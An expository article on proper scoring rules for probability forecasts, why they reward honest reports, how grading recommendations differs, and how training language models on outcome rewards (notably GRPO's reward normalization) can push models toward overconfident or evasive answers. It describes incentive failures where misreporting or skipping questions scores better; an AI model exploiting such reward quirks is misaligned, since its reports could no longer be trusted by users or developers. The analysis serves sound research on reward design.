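# Proper scoring rules for forecasts and outcome scoring of recommended actions

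## What is the difference between scoring a forecast and scoring a recommendation?

A proper scoring rule is a formula that grades probability forecasts against what later happens, and gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe. Weather forecasters and economists have long used these rules, and AI developers now train language models with them. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) reports a broad consensus across disciplines that scores for probability forecasts should be proper.

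Much advice contains no probability, such as when a doctor tells a patient to have surgery or a friend says to take the job. People grade this kind of advice by its results, as they do forecasts, but grading a recommendation requires knowing more than what happened.

### Rain and umbrellas

Suppose two advisors look at the same clouds. One says there is a 70% chance of rain. The other says to take an umbrella.

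The 70% is a forecast, a stated probability for an event that people will later see happen or not. People can only check this if the event is defined, and weather services define it. Marsh (2007), in *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*, explains that the US National Weather Service means the chance of at least 0.01 inch of rain at a particular point over a particular period, typically 12 hours. A rain gauge can show whether that much rain fell, and its reading doesn't depend on whether the listener carried an umbrella or even heard the forecast.

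One day's weather cannot show that 70% was the right probability of rain. Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, about 30% of the events given a probability of 0.7 will not happen. A grader can still score each day's forecast and average the scores over many days. The most familiar score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

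An advisor may state a probability that differs from the one he or she believes. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes a client who pays a meteorologist according to the stated chance of rain and whether it rains. A meteorologist who wants the most money will consider the expected score, which is the average over rain and no rain, weighted by the meteorologist's own belief. The payment scheme rewards misstatement if some other number has a better expected score than the honest one, which cannot happen under a proper scoring rule.

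"Take an umbrella" is a recommendation, advice that names an action. No gauge can check it, because whether it was good advice depends partly on the person who received it. Decision theorists describe that person's side of the matter with utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is for him or her. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the person takes the action:

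EU(action) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)

Under expected utility theory, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The recommendation changes even though the chance of rain and the walker's order of preference stay the same.

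The umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain exceeds 50% under the original utilities, or two thirds under the altered ones. Someone who hears only "take an umbrella" therefore learns that the advisor's estimate of the chance of rain is above some threshold, but not what the estimate or the threshold is. That threshold may also be based on utilities that differ from the listener's.

Meteorologists make a similar distinction. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, says a forecast can be good in three ways: it can match the forecaster's best judgement (consistency), match what happened (quality), or help somebody decide (value). A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value. The centre's guide also discusses airport fog, which has such serious consequences when missed that deliberately overforecasting it may be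 justified, even though squared-error scores penalize this heavily. A forecaster who does this adjusts the probability to reflect the airport's utilities, so it works partly as a recommendation.

Grading the umbrella advice also takes a comparison, because staying dry under an umbrella proves little unless we know how the walker would have fared without one. This comparison is easy because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so anyone who got home dry through a downpour knows they would have got wet without it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast this case with that of a policymaker who must decide during a drought whether to pay for a rain dance. If rain follows the dance, the policymaker still can't tell whether it would have rained anyway, because there is no way to observe the same week without the dance.

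Decisions often depend both on outcomes the action doesn't affect and on outcomes it does. Kleinberg and colleagues studied hip and knee replacements among older Americans, where the benefit builds up over the years a patient has left. Of the 98,090 recipients in their sample, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery, too soon to gain much from it. The researchers treated these deaths as something to predict, unaffected by the surgery, and left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself might have caused. Whether a joint stops hurting, however, depends on the treatment, and a patient who has the operation never finds out how the same joint would have done without it.

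Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe the general problem in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. A company is choosing between solar and wind power, and an expert gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. Each of these is a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome if the company takes a particular action. The company invests in solar and sees whether it profits, but nobody ever sees how wind, the unchosen branch, would have done.

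### A patient with two treatments

The example from here on is a patient with back pain who can have an operation or follow an exercise programme. The operation brings full recovery in 70% of cases and leaves the patient worse off in the other 30%. Exercise rarely brings full recovery, but it usually helps and rarely does harm. The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from clinical data.

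Two people with the same back problem and the same odds face this choice. One is an athlete whose career would end if the recovery were only partial. The other works in an office and could live happily with an occasional ache.

| | Full recovery | Partial recovery | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the operation | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Probability after exercise | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Utility for the athlete | 100 | 40 | 0 |
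| Utility for the office worker | 100 | 85 | 0 |

The 100 and the 0 only mark the ends of the scale, so the middle column is the one that shows each person's preferences. A utility of 85 means the office worker would be indifferent between a guaranteed partial recovery and a gamble with an 85% chance of full recovery and a 15% chance of ending up worse. The athlete would give up a guaranteed partial recovery for any such gamble with more than a 40% chance of full recovery.

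Neither of them attaches any special value to the operation as such, and it has no middle outcome, so its expected utility is the same for both:

0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × 0 = 70

For the athlete, exercise is worth much less:

0.10 × 100 + 0.85 × 40 + 0.05 × 0 = 44

For the office worker it is worth more:

0.10 × 100 + 0.85 × 85 + 0.05 × 0 = 82.25

So the athlete should have the operation and the office worker should exercise. They agree on every probability in the table. They even agree on the order of the outcomes, as the walkers with their umbrellas did. The whole disagreement comes from how much of a full recovery a partial one is worth, and the tipping point is a utility of about 71, where the two treatments come out level. (That the operation is worth 70 to both does not mean that both would gain equally from it. Each scale records one person's preferences, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia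 of Philosophy notes, there is no clear way to compare one person's utilities with another's.)

An advisor can give both patients the same two rows of probabilities and be right both times. But "Have the operation" is good advice for the athlete and poor advice for the office worker, so an advisor who gives only a recommendation has to know or guess which patient is asking. The advisor can't learn that from medical knowledge, however complete.

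### Rewards for AI advisors

Patients already take questions of this kind to AI systems. In a poll by KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). Yam reports that people do this to make a diagnosis and learn about treatments, among other reasons, and that nearly all of these users find the information helpful (*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026).

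A chatbot's answers depend partly on the rewards its developers used in training. A reward is a number assigned to an answer, and training makes answers with higher numbers more likely. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works well where a person can judge success at once, as with working code, but badly for hard personal decisions, where the answer a user wants to hear often isn't the one that serves them best. They propose rewarding later results instead, such as reduced regret or steady progress towards the user's goals.

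Developers can compute a reward from later results for either kind of advice. For forecasts the recipe is short. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a language model reads about a future event and states one probability, p. When the event has happened or failed to happen, the result y is 1 or 0, and the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed:

R = −(p − y)²

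The formula for scoring a forecast has no term for the forecast's reader. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, stress that training on such scores requires no one to label the data, because events resolve as time passes. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model that searched for its own evidence before answering, using a Brier-score reward on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket.

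Rewarding recommendations takes a more elaborate setup than rewarding forecasts. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which chatbots advised simulated customers on purchases, courses and restaurants. In the shopping version, the chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them and then buy one or none. A second language model played the customer and gave a hindsight rating, which is a judgement of the chatbot's service made after learning how the purchase had turned out.

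To check whether customers ended up better off, the researchers also had to define a measure of utility. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase missed a stated requirement scored −1. Anyone else scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. The researchers could calculate this because they had invented the customers and knew what each of them wanted. The chatbot did not have this information, and a company with real customers would have to ask them or guess.

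Outcome scoring grades a recommendation by how things turned out after someone followed it. Suppose a model tells the back patient to have the operation. The patient has it, and the model receives a high reward if the patient is doing well six months later. A developer could instead have the model state a 70% chance of full recovery after the operation and apply the Brier formula to the same medical record. Both rewards come from real results, so they may look like the same improvement to a developer who wants AI advice to be based on reality rather than flattery. Only the forecast's reward has a known guarantee of honesty, and that guarantee was worked out for events like rain, which the forecast does not affect. This leaves open when a reward computed from outcomes makes honest advice an AI advisor's best policy and when the advisor would score higher by saying something else.

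## Why does a proper scoring rule reward an honest forecast?

For forecasts, a few lines of algebra show why honesty gives the best expected score. Let p now be the forecaster's belief and q the probability the forecaster states. Under the Brier score the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The forecaster believes it will happen with probability p, so the expected penalty is

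p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out gives q² − 2pq + p, which is the same as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the stated probability q, which appears only in the squared gap between q and the forecaster's belief p. That gap is zero only when q equals p, so the honest report is the only one with the lowest expected penalty. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call the remaining term, p(1 − p), the entropy of the belief. Even an honest forecaster must expect this penalty, which is largest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%.

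A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Saying 90% instead would raise the expected penalty by 0.2² to 0.25, and saying 100% would raise it by 0.3² to 0.30.

The algebra uses the forecaster's belief, which can be wrong. If the true chance of rain is 70% but the forecaster sincerely believes it is 90%, the honest report is 90%. The forecaster expects an average penalty of 0.09 but will average 0.25. That gap is a good reason to examine the evidence more carefully, but not to report a probability the forecaster doesn't believe.

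Brier (1950) proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* because he worried that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau would end up "playing the system". They often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their marks than to work out the weather. The paper includes real forecasts for ten days, three of them rainy. These forecasts scored 0.19, better than the 0.42 for someone who said 30% every day. (Brier added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so these figures are twice what they would be on the scale used here.) Brier thought that a forecaster who tried to beat the system by writing down only zeros and ones would soon find that it didn't work.

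### The linear score and the log score

It matters that the Brier score squares the gap. Suppose a weather service instead pays forecasters the probability they gave to what happened, so that someone who said 70% earns 0.70 if it rains and 0.30 if it stays dry. This seems fair, since better forecasts earn more. But a forecaster who believes 70% and reports q expects

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

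and this keeps rising as q rises. Honesty earns 0.58 on average and a report of 100% earns 0.70, so anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not should claim to be certain of it. Penalizing the plain distance between forecast and result has the same effect, because that distance is just 1 minus the probability given to what happened.

Under the linear payment, raising the report by one percentage point gains 0.01 if it rains and loses 0.01 if it doesn't, whatever the starting report. A forecaster who thinks rain is more likely than not therefore expects to gain by raising the report all the way to 100%. Under the Brier score, which squares the error, going from 90% to 91% lowers the penalty by about 0.002 if it rains and raises it by about 0.018 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a worse score from that change. The expected decrease and increase in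 the penalty balance exactly when the report equals the belief.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the linear score also fails for continuous quantities, where it encourages forecasters to exaggerate whatever they think most likely.

Taking the logarithm of the same probability repairs the linear score. Under the log score, a forecaster with belief p who reports q expects

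p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression as q changes is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero when they are equal and negative when q is above p. So an honest report is again the only one that maximizes the expected score. With natural logarithms and a 70% belief, the expected score is −0.611 for an honest report and −0.765 for a report of 90%. The difference of 0.154 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

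The statistician I. J. Good introduced the log score in a 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society and published it in a paper the next year. *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), a reprint of that paper, describes the aim as encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates. The log score penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty under the log score, but a Brier penalty of only 1, which later good forecasts can offset.

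### A curve and its tangents

The Brier and log scores belong to an infinite family of proper rules, and one graph describes them all. Its horizontal axis is the forecaster's belief, from 0 to 1, and its vertical axis is the expected score. The Brier score gets a minus sign so that higher is better.

A report of 90% scores −0.01 if the event happens and −0.81 if it doesn't. Its expected score is the average of those two numbers, weighted by the forecaster's belief p that the event will happen, so it rises in a straight line from −0.81 at p = 0 to −0.01 at p = 1. Every other report has its own straight line. An honest forecaster changes the report whenever the belief changes, and so moves from line to line. The honest expected score is −p(1 − p), a curve that falls from zero at p = 0 to −0.25 at p = 0.5 and rises back to zero at p = 1.

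The line for 90% touches this curve at a belief of 90% and runs below it everywhere else. At a belief of 70%, the curve is at −0.21 and the line is at −0.25, so a forecaster who exaggerates to 90% lowers their expected score by 0.04.

Mathematicians call a curve that sags like this convex. A convex curve never dips below any of its tangents, the straight lines that touch it at a point, and this gives a recipe for making proper scoring rules. Draw any convex curve G above the beliefs from 0 to 1. When a forecaster reports q, draw the tangent at q. If the event happens, pay the tangent's height at the right edge. If it doesn't, pay the height at the left edge. In symbols, with G′(q) for the slope of the curve at q:

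score if the event happens = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

score if it does not = G(q) − qG′(q)

A forecaster with belief p who reports q expects a score of G(q) + (p − q)G′(q), which is the height at p of the tangent to G at q. An honest forecaster expects G(p), which is at least as large because no tangent lies above the curve.

Apart from some technical exceptions, this recipe produces every proper rule. Under any scoring rule, each possible report has a straight line showing its expected score at each belief, and the highest line at a given belief gives the best expected score the forecaster can get. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex. If honesty is always best, the line for the honest report must touch the upper edge at the forecaster's belief, which makes it a tangent there.

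Where the curve is straight, several reports share one tangent and score equally well. For example, suppose a rule gives 1 point if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens, and 0 otherwise. Its curve is a V, and a forecaster with a 70% belief expects 0.7 points from any report above 50%. No report has a higher expected score than the honest 70%, but 51% and 99% do just as well, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The curve for the log score, p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), bends everywhere and becomes vertical at the two edges, which produces the infinite penalty.

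John McCarthy, the computer scientist who designed the programming language Lisp, published this result for a finite number of outcomes in 1956. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit his paper with the first clear statement of what makes a rule proper. In 1971 Leonard Savage used proper rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalized McCarthy's result using the mathematics of convex functions. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) extended it to forecasts of almost any kind of quantity.

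The sagging curve also explains why more information lowers the expected penalty. Suppose the forecaster with a 70% belief can look at one more satellite image, which is equally likely to move the belief to 95% or 45%. The expected penalty for an honest forecast is 0.0475 at 95% and 0.2475 at 45%. These average 0.1475, compared with 0.21 without the image.

Whether a forecaster should pay for more information depends on the scoring rule. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) describe a forecaster who must state the chance that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, and who can pay to flip it any number of times today. Reporting 50% without flipping the coin is honest, and so is reporting what a thousand flips suggest. Under every proper rule, an honest report gets the best expected score in both cases, but some rules make many more flips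 worth paying for than others.

McCarthy (1956) had already asked how to get a weatherman to run the experiments his client would choose if they cost the client the same amount. In a letter about the paper, McCarthy (1981) explained that the solution amounts to selling the weatherman the client's business and adding a fair bet on the weather.

Proper rules can also rank two mistaken forecasts differently. Suppose the true probability is 90%, and one forecaster says 80% while another says 99%. On the Brier score, their mistakes add average penalties of 0.0100 and 0.0081, so the forecaster who said 99% does better. On the log score, the added penalties are 0.037 and 0.144, so the one who said 80% does much better. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, note that despite such differences most people use one of a few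 familiar rules. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that collecting more data doesn't resolve the difference. The choice therefore has to depend on which errors matter most for the purpose.

### Expected scores and actual scores

All of these results are about expected scores. On any one event, the honest forecaster can easily lose.

An honest forecaster knows that an event's true probability is 70% and forecasts 70%, while a rival forecasts 90%. If the event happens, the honest forecaster's penalty is 0.09 and the rival's is 0.01, so the rival is ahead by 0.08. If it doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.81, so the honest forecaster is ahead by 0.32. The rival therefore has a 70% chance of getting the better score.

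The honest forecaster's larger wins produce an average lead of 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04 per event. The lead on a single event varies much more than that, with a standard deviation of 0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.183. Over n independent events of this kind, chance typically moves the average lead by about 0.183/√n, the standard error. The lead of 0.04 reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck, when n is about 84.

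In a series of such events, the honest forecaster is ahead whenever fewer than 80% have happened, because 80% is halfway between the two forecasts. After ten events, the honest forecaster has a 62% chance of being ahead and the rival has a 15% chance; otherwise they are tied. After 84 events, the rival still has about a 2% chance of being ahead.

Smaller exaggerations take longer to expose, because halving the exaggeration halves the variation in the honest forecaster's lead but cuts the average lead to a quarter. The honest forecaster needs about 336 events to expose a rival who says 80%. These counts assume independent events. Forecasts for fifty seats in one election provide far less evidence than forecasts for fifty independent events, because a single polling error can affect all the seat forecasts.

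The comparison also has to use the same events for both forecasters. Someone who forecasts rain in a desert and honestly believes the chance is 1% nearly every day expects a penalty of about 0.01. Someone who faces a toss-up every day expects 0.25 but may be just as skilled.

Meteorologists try to allow for this with skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast such as the usual local frequency of rain. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when built on a proper score. Suppose the reference forecast is 30%, and each day the grader divides the forecaster's Brier penalty by the reference's. The reference's penalty is 0.49 on a wet day and 0.09 on a dry one, so the division makes errors on dry days count more than five times as much as errors on wet days. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain then gets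 the best expected score by saying 30%. Averaging the penalties over many days before dividing can reduce the distortion. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 that the benefit of misreporting then becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem needs five conditions, and a forecaster may do better by misreporting when any one of them fails.

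The forecast must not affect whether the grader sees the outcome. Suppose a bank asks an analyst to forecast whether applicants will repay their loans. It lends only if the forecast is at least 80%, and it scores only the loans it makes. An analyst who believes an applicant has an 85% chance of repaying expects a penalty of 0.1275 for saying so, but can avoid any penalty by saying 79%, because the bank then won't make the loan. Some gaps in the record are harmless, however. Dawid and Musio describe a proper score for survival times that still works when observation of some cases stops early, provided that the stopping carries no information about how long those cases would have survived.

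The forecast must also have no effect on whether the event happens. For example, a bank might have a 20% chance of failing if a famous analyst forecasts 20%, but a 95% chance if the analyst forecasts 95% and frightens the depositors. Either forecast would be accurate, but the expected penalty is 0.16 for the 20% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% forecast, so the analyst can expect a better score by causing a run on the bank.

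A proper scoring rule ensures that honesty is the best policy only if the forecaster has no other stake in the number. Suppose a flood forecaster also sells insurance, and each extra percentage point in the stated chance of a flood brings in sales worth 0.002 on the Brier scale. The best report is then ten points above the forecaster's belief. A small side interest can have this effect because the expected Brier penalty is almost flat near the honest report, where a one-point misstatement adds only 0.0001. Making the score's stakes ten times larger would cut the distortion to one point.

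The case for honesty assumes that the forecaster wants the highest expected score, but people who dislike risk may not. Suppose a forecaster earns $100 minus $100 times the Brier penalty, and believes an event has a 70% chance. An honest forecast pays $91 if the event happens and $51 if it doesn't, for an average of $79. Saying 50% pays $75 either way, and someone with $75 of rent due tonight may prefer that. One remedy is to pay in chances of winning a single prize, with a better score giving a better chance. This removes the reason to play safe if the forecaster cares only about the overall chance of winning, which is also an assumption. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) describes a wide gap between the theory of how to recover people's beliefs, which relies on strong assumptions of this kind, and the experiments that try to do it.

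Finally, the reward has to depend on the forecaster's own score, not on finishing first. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and a prize goes to whoever has the best score on that one event, with a random draw to break ties. If everyone is honest, each has a 1% chance of winning. If only one forecaster says 71% instead, that forecaster wins outright whenever the event happens, so their chance of winning rises to 70%. Their expected Brier penalty rises only from 0.2100 to 0.2101.

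## Does the guarantee survive when a language model is trained on it?

The theorem is about a forecaster who chooses the report with the best expected score. When a language model is trained, an optimizer instead adjusts it towards high-scoring answers. The guarantee carries over only if these adjustments, averaged over many events, push the stated probability towards the one the evidence supports. Whether they do depends on the optimizer as well as the scoring rule.

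### From a resolved event to a reward

Developers can train a forecaster on events that have already resolved by picking a date before each outcome was known and hiding everything published after it. Turtel and colleagues did this in *Future-as-Label* with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. They collected news articles up to a cutoff date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. A second language model, which could read later articles but never saw the forecasts, determined whether each event had happened.

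The model in training then read the question and the earlier articles and made four separate attempts, each ending in a probability. A program computed each attempt's log score. The optimizer compared each score with the average of the four and made the model more likely to produce the above-average attempts, including their reasoning.

When the evidence supports 70%, a forecast of 90% scores better than one of 70% if the event happens, but worse by a larger margin if it doesn't. Over many such events, training therefore favours 70%. The optimizer pushes a forecast of 90% towards 70% whether it is dishonest or sincere but mistaken. Training on outcomes can therefore improve a model's beliefs as well as its reports, but a good score afterwards doesn't show that the reports match the beliefs.

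Using past events satisfies two of the theorem's conditions. The forecast can't change an event that is already over, and the grader sees the outcome whatever the forecast was. Turtel and colleagues discarded questions that the second model couldn't resolve with confidence, but they did so before training, so no forecast could influence which questions stayed.

It is hard to keep outcomes hidden from a model trained on past events. Xu et al. distinguish two kinds of leak. The articles a model reads may contain information from after the forecast date, or the model may have learned the outcome during its original training. In either case, training rewards the model for knowing the answer rather than forecasting it. Turtel et al. used only events that resolved after Qwen3-32B's knowledge cutoff. Afifi et al. let their model search the web, but they blocked betting sites, removed pages dated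 after the cutoff, and had another model check the remaining pages.

Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Training improved the Brier score by 27%, from 0.2472 to 0.1793. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, so the untrained model was barely better than that. Training also halved the calibration error, from 0.2175 to 0.1042. This error is the average gap between the forecast probability and how often the events happened, after grouping forecasts into ten bins by probability. On 500 automatically generated questions, the Brier score improved by 19% and the calibration error fell by about two thirds.

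Sampling more answers did not produce the same gain. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved its Brier score on the Metaculus questions only to 0.2390. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.2111.

Calibration can improve while knowledge stays limited, as it did in the model that Afifi and colleagues trained. The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. But both scores are worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The questions were hard because the researchers had kept only those with uncertain outcomes, meaning a betting market price between 10% and 90%. When the researchers gave the models the market price, the models' forecasts moved close to it, and no model was reliably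 more accurate than the price.

The reward also had to score attempts that gave no forecast. An attempt with a forecast received 1 minus its Brier penalty, so a forecast of 50% always received 0.75, while an attempt without one received 0.55. The model submitted a forecast in 79% of attempts before training and in nearly all of them afterwards. If attempts without a forecast had received 0.80, the model would have maximized its expected reward by skipping every uncertain question, just as the bank's analyst avoided a penalty by making sure the bank refused the loan.

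### Five proper rules, five forecasters

Every strictly proper rule has the same best report. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of rule still matters when a developer trains a model. They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on the same 7,076 questions about news events, changing only the scoring rule.

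All five rules are strictly proper. Two were the Brier and log scores. The third, the spherical score, divides the probability given to what happened by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast. The other two came from the beta family, which lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors are penalized most. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%. The researchers then tested each model on 965 questions it had not seen.

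| Rule used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 1,089 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 454 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 2,692 |

Training with each of the five rules improved the base model. A forecaster who always said 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have had a Brier score of about 0.204. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score, and the log-trained model had the lowest calibration error. Beta(8,8) did worst on both measures and barely improved calibration.

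The same report is best under every rule, but the rules penalize mistakes by different amounts. Suppose a model forecasts 10% when the evidence supports 5%, and 55% when it supports 50%. The Brier score adds an expected penalty of 0.0025 for each mistake. The log score adds 0.017 for the first and 0.005 for the second, so the model gains more than three times as much by correcting the low forecast. Beta(8,8) instead weights a small error near 50% more than a thousand times as heavily as one near 10%, so a model trained on it can stay badly wrong about unlikely events with almost no penalty. Most events in this dataset did not happen, which may be why the rule did so poorly.

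These differences would matter less with unlimited data and training, since every rule's expected score peaks at the same forecast. But each model had only 200 training steps, and a rule that is nearly flat over part of the probability scale gives the optimizer little signal there.

The models also differed in the kinds of error they made. The researchers used a statistical model to separate bias (forecasts too high or too low overall), information (how much the forecasts reflect what will happen) and noise (random variation unrelated to the outcome). The Brier-trained model gained most from better information, while the log-trained model had the least noise. Noise matters more to someone who acts on a single forecast than to someone who averages many, because averaging cancels out much of it.

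This experiment doesn't establish which rule is best. The researchers trained only one model per rule for the main comparison, and the gap between 0.1648 and 0.1653 is small enough to come from chance in training. When they repeated the Brier and log runs with three random seeds, small differences in overall score depended on the seed, but the contrast between information and noise remained. The models also used very different amounts of computation. The model with the longest answers averaged about seven times the length of the model with the shortest.

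### How an optimizer can shift the target

These experiments used versions of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that became popular for teaching models mathematics. For each question, the model makes a group of attempts, perhaps 16, and a program scores them. The optimizer subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so that better attempts get positive numbers and worse ones get negative numbers. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are:

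advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The optimizer then makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and attempts with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Subtracting the group's average reward does no harm. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a group of G attempts, it multiplies the expected adjustment by 1 − 1/G, which is 15/16 for a group of 16, and leaves its direction unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation, which puts every group's rewards on a common scale, can do harm. All the attempts in a group face the same outcome, and their rewards may be much more spread out if the event doesn't happen than if it does. The division then shrinks the adjustment more when the event doesn't happen.

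Consider a group of just two attempts, one saying 70% and the other 90%, when the evidence supports 70%. The 90% attempt's Brier score is again better by 0.08 if the event happens and worse by 0.32 if it doesn't, so subtracting the average gives it an advantage of +0.04 or −0.16. Its expected advantage is

0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02

so training moves away from 90%, as it should. The standard deviation is 0.04 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, and dividing by it turns the two advantages into +1 and −1. The expected advantage becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training moves towards 90%. The rule punished exaggeration by making its losses larger than its wins. After the division only the number of wins counts, and the exaggerated forecast wins 70% of the time.

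Ye and colleagues give a formula for what happens in large groups. Let q(k) be the probability that the evidence supports for outcome k, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the attempts' rewards if k happens. Standard GRPO then pushes the model towards a different set of probabilities:

target(k) = [q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)] / [sum over all outcomes j of q(j) / (σ(j) + ε)]

Suppose the evidence supports 0.7 for yes and 0.3 for no, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 if the answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no. Ignoring ε, dividing each probability by its standard deviation gives 0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The target for yes is then 7/8.5, or about 0.82, instead of the honest 0.7. The target equals the honest probabilities only if the standard deviation is the same for every outcome.

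The target also moves as the model changes. Suppose the attempts cluster closely around a probability m, with a small standard deviation s. Under the Brier score, the rewards then have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − m)s if the event happens and 2ms if it doesn't. Putting these into the formula gives

odds of the target = odds supported by the evidence × odds of m

where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the attempts start around an honest 70%, the target is about 84%. Once they reach 84%, the target is about 93%, and after that 97%. The same calculation holds for the log score. Whenever the evidence favours yes, even slightly, the target stays ahead of the attempts until they reach the top of the scale.

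In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) first tested a minimal model that chose a probability from 1% to 99% for questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of yes answers. After training with standard GRPO on the log score, the model gave 99% for every category with a rate above half and 1% for every category with a rate below half. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when the researchers removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

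They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on real experiments in which biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down individual genes. The model had to state the probability that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. Calibration error was 0.292 when the optimizer divided by the standard deviation and 0.036 when it didn't. Two other common optimizers that don't use this division, PPO and RLOO, also produced well-calibrated models.

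Checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. If a forecast counts as correct when it is on the right side of 50%, the model was right 67% of the time with the division and 68% without it. Bereket and Leskovec also caution that a model's answers may be calibrated even if the text it writes before answering contains no careful reasoning about uncertainty.

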